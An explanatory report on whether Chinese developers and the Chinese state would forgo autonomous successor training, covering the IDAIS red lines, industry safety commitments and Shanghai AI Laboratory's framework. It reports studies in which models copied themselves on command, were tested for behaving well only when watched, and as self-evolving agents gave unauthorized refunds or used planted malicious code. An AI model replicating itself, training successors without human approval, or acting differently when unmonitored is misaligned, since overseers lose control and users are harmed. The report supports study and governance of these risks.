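# Whether Chinese developers and the Chinese state would forgo autonomous successor training

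## The argument from a less careful rival, and what would count against it

In autonomous successor training, an AI system designs and trains a model at least as capable as itself, and no human approves or takes part in the decisive steps. Those steps include choosing what to build, committing computing power to a training run, judging the result and deploying the new model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote of such a system in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet", but some people in the industry expect it soon. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The economics newsletter Noahpinion called the use of AI to design better AI, and whether to curb it, the biggest question in the debate about slowing AI development.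 A common objection to any curb is that a less careful rival, usually named as China, would go ahead anyway.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. Writers often use the term for autonomous successor training as well, which causes confusion. Anthropic defines RSI as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that RSI was already starting to happen across the industry, at a time when people still directed the work. Improvement can be recursive even if people approve every step, and a system could train a successor unsupervised without that successor being any better at AI development. RSI can also be partial. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin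 and colleagues (2026) give the example of AI that curates or creates training data for the next generation of models, and think it plausible that this already happens.

A company that reports using its model to help build the next one is not necessarily doing autonomous successor training. It may be doing assisted research, in which people decide what to investigate and how, and AI writes code or runs experiments as instructed. Or it may be doing supervised automation, in which AI runs the research but people set the goal and approve the results. In autonomous successor training, AI trains the next model without human help or approval.

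An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is an example of supervised automation. The company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and nobody designed a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) this way.

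Human approval separates supervised automation from autonomous successor training, but it can weaken until managers sign whatever arrives and no longer control the work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic nonetheless considers it most likely that AI will speed up the work while humans keep control of research and development.

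### The premise and its four claims

The less careful rival premise is the claim that if one country restrains its AI developers, a rival will not restrain its own and will gain as a result. American politicians relied on it in September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

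Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more elaborate case in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution, and that only a healthy lead for the democracies would leave room for safety, because they could give up some of that lead to proceed carefully.

The premise is also common in online arguments. A poster called DMMF on the Effective Altruism Forum complained of hearing in nearly every discussion that "if we don't build AGI, then China will", and of never seeing anyone seriously challenge it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) DMMF doubted the claim, arguing that China had trouble obtaining advanced chips and that powerful AI might threaten the ruling party.

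Supporters of limits also accept part of the premise. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China might not slow down, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and also asks for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

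Johnson and Trump were talking about AI development as a whole, and both left some room for safeguards. Johnson told NBC that "we have to put up some guardrails" (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*), and Trump said much the same (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Autonomous successor training is one practice within AI development. A government could refuse every general slowdown and still require a person to approve each training run, so China's attitude to a slowdown doesn't show whether it would accept this narrower limit.

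Applied to China and to autonomous successor training, the premise breaks into four claims:

1. Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier for their choices to matter.
2. They would not restrain themselves.
3. The Chinese state would not restrain them.
4. Neither the developers nor the state would hold back even if the United States did.

The premise fails if any one of these is false.

Qi quotes JPMorgan's analysis that Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 "landed close to the US capability frontier". How much a given gap matters depends on how capability grows. If two developers follow the same path a few months apart and capability grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. Genewein and colleagues explain that RSI could instead produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with capability. In the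 simplest case, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. A leader who is G months ahead is then 1 + G/(T − t) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, the leader is 1.25 times as capable a year before T and twice as capable three months before T.

Under sustained hyperbolic growth, whoever kept going while a rival stopped would gain enormously. But Genewein and colleagues call such growth a strong assumption, because frictions usually slow it into an S-curve. If growth levels off, the follower catches up and a lead of a few months is worth little.

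Self-restraint by developers is hard to show because it has to cover every company able to do the training. Anton Leicht, discussing American companies in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), observes that if one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains. The same holds in China. The premise also leaves out the possibility that Chinese companies might not want to do the training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is content to trail by a year or two while it applies AI to robots and weapons, and that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement". Lack of interest would defeat the premise just as self-restraint would, though it might end at the first sign that the method worked.

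A state can bind all its companies at once, so the relevant evidence would be a rule that covers successor training, carries penalties, and has a record of enforcement.

The claim about American restraint is the hardest to test, because the United States has not held back. Trump refused to, and the dialogue on "super intelligence" that Bessent described in November 2026 includes no commitment to slow development, according to the ChinaTechNews report *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). So nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to reciprocal restraint, in which each side holds back on condition that the other does too. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks Beijing's opposition to a slowdown reflects geopolitics more than a permanent stance, and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Singer also points out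 that the science of verifying such promises is at an early stage. Even a Chinese government willing to reciprocate might decline if it could not check what American laboratories were doing.

### Less careful than whom

"Less careful" is a comparison, and the leading American laboratories openly aim to automate AI research. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also says that this system will work "under human supervision", that people will still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy, and that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

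Anthropic has gone further and now requires itself to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, Parekh writes in *AI* (2026), while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Both companies set their limits themselves. Garekar noted in September that the United States had no safety laws specific to AI, and that an executive order of June 2026 let companies choose whether the government reviews their new models.

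A Chinese developer would have to fall below this standard to count as less careful. A laboratory in Beijing that required a person to approve every training run would be doing roughly what OpenAI says it does. If Chinese law required that approval, China would be stricter on this point than American federal law.

Some Chinese commentators assume the same about the United States. "No company will actually slow down," the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi. Ma thinks the Americans want others to slow down while they keep going. When both sides believe this, each can cite the other's progress as a reason to continue.

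### The Chinese companies and state bodies

Seven companies account for most of the evidence about Chinese developers:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous for its R1 model in January 2025.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, which makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, which makes the Kimi models.
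- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which makes the Qwen models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company that develops language, speech and video models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which runs the chatbot Doubao.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, which makes the Hunyuan models.

Several of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

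On the state's side, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services. The standards committee TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and how to handle them. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the government, backs the companies' joint safety commitments. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for the Chinese government in disputes with the United States. The Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping has authority over all of them.

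### How much a statement or an act should count

Chinese scientists have signed a red line against AI that improves itself without human approval. A red line is a limit that its authors say must not be crossed, whatever the benefit. A commenter who replied to DMMF thought such a text should hardly change anyone's opinion of what China would do. The commenter wrote that it is "completely costless" for the Chinese government to signal restraint, because China is nowhere near having anything to restrain. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that someone without the stated intention would be unlikely to perform, because it requires giving something up.

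Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how large the difference can be. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. If there is a 30% chance that China would keep a rule requiring human approval before an AI system trains its successor, then out of 1,000 possible Chinas, 300 would be willing to keep the rule and 700 would not. If a willing state would publicly endorse human control 90% of the time, and an unwilling one would do so 70% of the time because the statement is easy to make and well received abroad, then 270 willing states and 490 unwilling ones would make it. Someone who hears the statement should therefore raise the chance of willingness from 30% to about 36% (270 out of 760).

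By comparison, halting a leading company's training run because no human had approved it would be a costly act. If a willing state would do this 50% of the time and an unwilling one 10%, then 150 willing states and 70 unwilling ones would do it. Seeing the act would therefore raise the chance that the state is willing to 150 in 220, or about 68%. The same method can be used to assess the absence of a statement or an act.

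| Observation (all numbers illustrative) | If willing | If unwilling | Chance of willingness, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| State makes the statement | 90% | 70% | about 36% |
| State declines to make it | 10% | 30% | about 13% |
| State performs the costly act | 50% | 10% | about 68% |
| State does not perform it | 50% | 90% | about 19% |

The ratio between the two middle columns determines how much each piece of evidence counts. On these numbers, it would take seven independent statements to outweigh one act that requires a sacrifice, and a government repeating its own line seven times counts as only one statement. But a refusal to make such an easy statement would be a bad sign.

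Acts that set a developer or state back are weaker evidence when they could have other motives. Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh reports, which could put it behind its competitors. But David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had argued in September that companies calling for a slowdown were concerned about product liability as well as safety, according to Garekar. A Chinese regulator might likewise stop a training run over censorship, or to discipline a company that had fallen out of favor. If an unwilling state would stop a run 30% of the time instead of 10%, seeing it do so would raise the chance that the state is willing to forgo autonomous successor training to only about 42%.

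The 19% in the table assumes that the state had an occasion to act and did not. If no Chinese company has yet been able to attempt autonomous successor training, the government has had no such run to halt, and its inaction is little evidence either way. Promises are weak evidence for the same reason, since a laboratory gives up nothing by promising not to do what its models cannot do. It gives up more as the models improve, so a pledge from a company that could break it next month deserves more weight than the same pledge did when the commenter dismissed it.

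## The human-approval red line signed by Chinese scientists

Chinese scientists endorsed a limit on autonomous successor training in March 2024, when no AI model was close to being able to do it. They did so in Beijing at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes the dialogues, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research center.

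At the first dialogue, near Oxford, participants had already recommended "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They had not specified the lines. In Beijing they named five, covering autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The first, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that AI may copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approve and assist, and that no system "should be able to" do so otherwise. This ban covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

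### What the wording permits and forbids

The further sentence brings successor training under the ban. An AI system that trains a new model does not alter itself, so without that sentence a developer could have argued that no self-improvement had taken place.

The line requires human assistance as well as approval, so it is stricter than a rule requiring only approval. Besides autonomous successor training, it would rule out a training run that a manager approved but in which AI did all the work. It clearly allows assisted research. Whether it allows supervised automation is debatable, because setting the goal and checking the results may not count as assistance. The line therefore might or might not allow OpenAI's planned automated researcher, which is supposed to work under human supervision.

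The words "should be able to" are ambiguous too. Taken literally, they forbid building a system that could train its successor unaided, even if it never did. Read more loosely, they require developers to deny such a system the computing power and permissions it would need to do so. The organizers' summary, which describes a ban on developing systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve", supports the literal reading.

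The signatories left the main terms undefined:

- **Approval.** It could come from an engineer, a chief executive or a regulator. "Explicit" excludes approval by silence, but not one blanket permission for a hundred training runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and helps it to improve itself has met both conditions.
- **Assistance.** There is no minimum. Starting the job and paying for the electricity might be enough.
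- **Improvement.** It could mean only changes to a model's trained parameters, or also better software around the model.
- **Similar or greater abilities.** The statement contains no measure of ability. A new model that was better at AI research and worse at everything else would be hard to classify.

The statement was not binding. Its signatories called for ways to test the red lines before any system was likely to cross them, and they put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that governments register large training runs and that access to global markets depend on audited compliance.

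Later in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI could copy itself (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They gave software for running commands on a computer to two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They told each model to replicate itself and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

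The models copied existing files and trained nothing, so the study is mostly of historical interest for successor training. But it shows that whether a model has crossed the red line can depend on how the wording is read. A person had told the models to replicate, which looks like approval, but nobody had assisted them. On a strict reading that requires both approval and assistance, the two models had crossed the line, yet they remained available for download.

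### Who signed

The list of signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes 13 people from Chinese institutions:

| Signatory | Post |
|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences; winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu |
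| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College; director of its Institute for AI International Governance |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs; head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy |
| Zeng Yi | Director of an AI ethics and governance center at the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| HongJiang Zhang | Founding chairman of BAAI |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of BAAI; professor at Peking University |
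| Wang Zhongyuan | Director of BAAI |
| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for AI |
| Zhang Peng | Founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, now Z.ai |
| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of the AI company RealAI |
| Edward Tian | Chairman of the investment firm China Broadband Capital and of the software group AsiaInfo |

Two of the seven main Chinese developers, Z.ai and ByteDance, had someone senior among the signatories. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax or Tencent signed. The signature of Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, matters most for whether developers would restrain themselves, because a chief executive, unlike a professor, can stop a training run. But his signature did not make the red line company policy, and Z.ai has since made plans for models that train themselves.

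On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. Officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' own account. The organizers named no official or ministry and reported no commitment. A government that did not intend to keep the line could have expressed the same enthusiasm out of politeness.

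### Venice, Shanghai and London

IDAIS met again in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that frontier developers must show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". For the most capable models, developers would submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment".

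The Venice text repeated the human-approval line and strengthened it. The Beijing text had not specified who must approve, whereas under the Venice text approval could come from outside the company and before the next round of training. The participants also proposed research into ways for states to check each other's declarations of large training runs, without which reciprocal restraint would rest on trust. However, they cited the Beijing lines only as examples and wrote that scientists still had to build more consensus on red lines. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, signed in Venice, but Zhang Peng and ByteDance's Li Hang did not.

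The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was mainly about deception. The signatories of its statement warned that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organization whose chief executive took part, lists their three demands: safety assurance from developers, "global verifiable behavioral red lines", and investment in AI that is safe by design. Its summary does not mention a red line on self-improvement.

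The word "behavioral" marks a change from the Beijing statement. A limit on behavior would let a company build a system capable of training its successor, provided the system did not do so without approval. That is weaker than a ban on the capability, though perhaps more realistic now that companies want the capability for ordinary research.

The Shanghai signatories included people closer to China's regulatory system. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, and both chair working groups of the AIIA, the industry alliance. Fudan's Pan Xudong also signed. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, was the only signatory from a Chinese company that develops large models; no one from Z.ai signed.

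The fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, dropped the red line. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse. They expected people with few resources to gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. The full declaration, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), contains no red lines and nothing on AI that improves itself. The signatories mentioned loss of control only in the closing paragraph, as one of the risks ahead. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

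They did ask for something firmer than a voluntary promise, a "legal compact" under which certain hacking capabilities would trigger testing and delayed release. The United States and China would bear particular responsibility. But these checks would come before a model's release, so a company that let its model train a successor in-house, and released neither, would not face them.

The London declaration left out the Beijing line, though nobody withdrew it. The urgency of cyberattacks may explain the change of subject, and governments may also find it easier to agree on stopping terrorists than on limiting their own companies. But when the scientists wrote the line, developers could have followed it without giving anything up. By 2026 leading laboratories were openly automating AI research, so following it would have required a real sacrifice.

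### Superintelligence and Zeng Yi's alternative

Some of the same people supported a broader ban in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Andrew Yao and Zhang Peng as signatories, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Ya-Qin Zhang.

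Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Nobody had signed from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The only chief executive to endorse the ban was Zhang Peng of Z.ai, a Chinese company, which counts against the idea that Chinese developers are uniformly less careful.

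Signing may have required little of Zhang. A few weeks earlier he had called superintelligence too vague a concept to attach to a date, and had said that AI was likely to surpass people only in some respects by 2030, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. A ban on something so remote and vague hardly affects next year's products. The statement also covers a result, superintelligence, and leaves the method open, so a company could have AI train several generations of successors before anyone agreed that superintelligence was close.

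Zeng Yi signed the Beijing statement but later criticized it in a paper with Guan and other colleagues. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* says the statement's five red lines appear to have been drawn up in a "somewhat ad hoc manner", without a theory to justify them. It proposes deriving red lines from the way an AI catastrophe would unfold: something triggers a failure, the AI system starts to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. Red lines should therefore screen out dangerous triggers, let people respond quickly to a failure, and slow the spread of its effects.

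The authors therefore drew four red lines. AI must not bypass human oversight, help anyone act against masses of people without their consent, rewrite the operating rules of infrastructure, or independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity. They placed self-improvement under the research line but thought that line would only partly address it.

That red line on research restricts successor training less than the one Zeng had signed. A developer could argue that building a more capable model is beneficial research because the model would help cure diseases. Zeng and colleagues did want people to oversee each stage of risky research and keep control of critical decisions. But requiring oversight is weaker than requiring approval and assistance, since a person can watch a process without taking part in it. So even Chinese scientists who want such a limit haven't settled on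 the Beijing wording.

### Whether the scientists can influence policy

Although the professors who signed run neither companies nor ministries, Zhang Peng runs a company, and several signatories have advised the state for years. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue also chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI, and Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise the same year.

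Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu also helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI and CAICT. Its founding proposals included scientific agreement on red lines and early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic risks. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a center at China's main economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that CnAISDA had government support. According to Concordia AI, he was the first official to do so.

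CnAISDA has little power of its own. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, its main job was to represent China abroad, and it showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. It had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Its website existed only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The researchers concluded that the government probably backed it mainly to gain a voice in international discussions. An institute of this kind could not stop a training run and might not know that one was under way.

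Scientists without formal power can still influence policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi and that experts' ideas help frame it. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang stated that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements in forming policy. Zhang co-founded the dialogues and gave no example, so his claim is weak evidence.

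A better example is Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who was not among those who signed in Beijing. Zheng briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, on AI in April 2025. Three months later, Zheng warned a conference in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", Concordia AI reports. At least one scientist with that concern has therefore briefed China's leaders, though it isn't known whether Zheng raised it then.

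Official documents now contain similar warnings. MIRI, an American nonprofit, collected encouraging statements in its 2026 memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The memo quotes a September 2026 text in which the standards committee TC260 wrote of AI's "recursive self-improvement". It is hard to tell whether scientists caused this change. Officials may have reached the same view from watching the technology, or may have promoted scientists who already agreed with them. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford publication, doubted in 2026 that China's leaders shared the safety community's worries about AI with the wrong goals.

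The signatures are better evidence of what Beijing tolerates than of what it will adopt. Senior Chinese academics work in institutions that the party supervises, and Yao has signed all five IDAIS statements. He would probably have stopped if the leadership had objected. But the government can let scientists argue for a human-approval rule without adopting one. Until it adopts one, each company decides for itself whether a person must approve the training of its next model.

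## Safety commitments published by Chinese developers

Most of the leading Chinese developers have publicly promised to run safety teams and to test their models before release. None of their joint commitments requires a person to approve, or take part in, the training of the next model. Six of the seven main developers signed at least one such document:

| Developer | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Framework of its own by late 2026 |
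|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed May 2024 | Signed | Joint framework with Concordia AI |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Signed | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | Signed | None known |
| Alibaba | No | Signed | None known |
| ByteDance | No | Signed through its cloud company, Volcano Engine | None known |
| Tencent | No | Signed | None known |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | None known |

### The Seoul commitments

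The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, just before a follow-up summit in Paris, as MLex (2025) reported.

Signatories promise to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess the risks of their models and when they might not deploy one. They also promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds. Because this promise covers development, a company could use it to rule out autonomous successor training. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the text does not specifically mention AI that does AI research or human approval of training.

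The commitments are voluntary. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article written after Shanghai's World AI Conference of July 2025, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven among signatories outside China. Z.ai had signed more than a year earlier, so lack of time does not adequately explain its failure to comply.

### The industry alliance's commitments

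In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The signatories listed in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) include six of the seven main developers (all but Moonshot AI), as well as Baidu, Huawei, Ant, SenseTime, iFlytek and China Mobile.

The companies took on six duties:

- Appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and manage risks throughout development and deployment.
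- Have specialists attack each model to find its weaknesses before releasing or updating it.
- Protect training data and users' data.
- Secure the hardware and software that the models run on.
- Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
- Study the risks of new applications, such as AI agents and robots.

The text contains no numerical thresholds, and companies are to define "realistic safety risk baselines" themselves. The last duty comes closest to addressing successor training, because the risks to study include "uncontrollable elements" in agents. A company could meet that duty by publishing a paper on runaway agents and still have its own agents train the next model. The testing duty applies before a release or update, so it need not cover a model that a company uses only in-house.

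The commitments carry no penalties, but CAICT, the state research institute that works closely with the alliance, followed up by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by March 15, 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as references. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) took this follow-up as a sign of serious intent and called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. Still, CAICT's requests did not involve inspecting training runs.

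Chinese companies signed a slightly expanded version of the earlier commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, under CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The signatories added a promise to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) interprets as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The addition covers only abuse by people, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory that lets its own model train a successor. DeepSeek did not join this second round, according to AI Frontiers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen companies have also signed AIIA-led commitments on the safety of AI agents. The state has separate rules on agents.

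### The Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the most detailed Chinese document. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it with Concordia AI in July 2025, and version 2.0 followed in July 2026. The framework is meant as a model for other developers, and no company has to adopt it.

In the framework, a red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as making it easier to acquire dangerous biological agents. A yellow line is an early warning that a model may be getting close to one. The laboratory had set out the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which recommends basic testing for models below the yellow line and stricter checks for those above it. The lines divide models into three zones:

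- **Green.** The developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow.** The developer needs stronger safeguards and must control how the model is deployed.
- **Red.** The developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

Assessors classify a model by considering where it will run, who or what could cause harm, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. The same model can therefore be acceptable in a closed test environment but too dangerous with access to a bank's computers.

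The red zone is the only provision in the Chinese documents that could stop a company from developing a model as well as from releasing it. The laboratory also tests for "uncontrolled AI R&D" (research and development) as a separate risk, which it defines as AI that appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. A model that openly trained its successor without human approval would not meet that definition, but it would violate the scientists' Beijing red line, which requires human approval and assistance even if the AI is honest.

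### Tests of uncontrolled AI research

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. None crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research and development.

Two experiments tested models for deception. In the first, researchers gave each model prompts designed to make it break its safety rules, telling it in some cases that it was being evaluated and in others that it was in unmonitored use. A model that behaved well only when watched would be faking its good behavior. Most models passed, though some advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception. In the second, researchers asked models to judge whether their own answers were safe and led them to believe that the results would affect how soon developers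 could improve the models' capabilities. The researchers compared judgments made with and without monitoring and found no clear manipulation.

Neither experiment included a task in which a model had to design or train another model, so the result does not show how well, if at all, a model can do AI research.

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to covering self-improvement. It studied agents that change their own memory and tools as they work, and used the term "misevolution" for changes that made an agent less safe.

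In the memory experiment, 11 models kept records of past tasks that had earned good feedback and consulted similar records when given a new task. For example, an agent might learn that customers give high ratings for refunds, and then offer unauthorized refunds. The experiment covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and a Google model judged whether each response was safe.

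In a second experiment, with 371 cases, agents searched GitHub for code to use and found code into which the researchers had inserted malicious instructions. The researchers then repeated both experiments with a written reminder to put safety first. The table gives results for five Chinese and four American models. The memory columns show averages across the four fields.

| Model | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | With memory and reminder | Used malicious code | Used it despite reminder |
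|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai GLM-4.7 | 20% | 80% | 53% | 93% | 60% |
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-max | 13% | 73% | 70% | 94% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 13% | 75% | 63% | 82% | 66% |
| ByteDance Doubao-seed-1.8 | 20% | 78% | 68% | 88% | 83% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 10% | 63% | 33% | 84% | 21% |
| Google Gemini-3-Pro | 13% | 78% | 38% | 95% | 3% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 3% |
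| xAI Grok-4 | 13% | 75% | 58% | 94% | 70% |

Memory made every model except Claude much less safe, whichever country it came from. The models differed more with the reminder, which mostly stopped the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from using malicious code, while the Chinese models and xAI's Grok usually still used it. With only 40 cases, small differences in the memory columns mean little. All these companies have since released newer models.

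Agents also reused tools that they had built themselves. Across 25 cases per model, the rate of unsafe reuse ranged from 24% to 56%. For Moonshot's model, it rose from 40% to 52% with the reminder, a difference of three cases. Liu and colleagues concluded that reminders alone cannot control agents that keep changing themselves.

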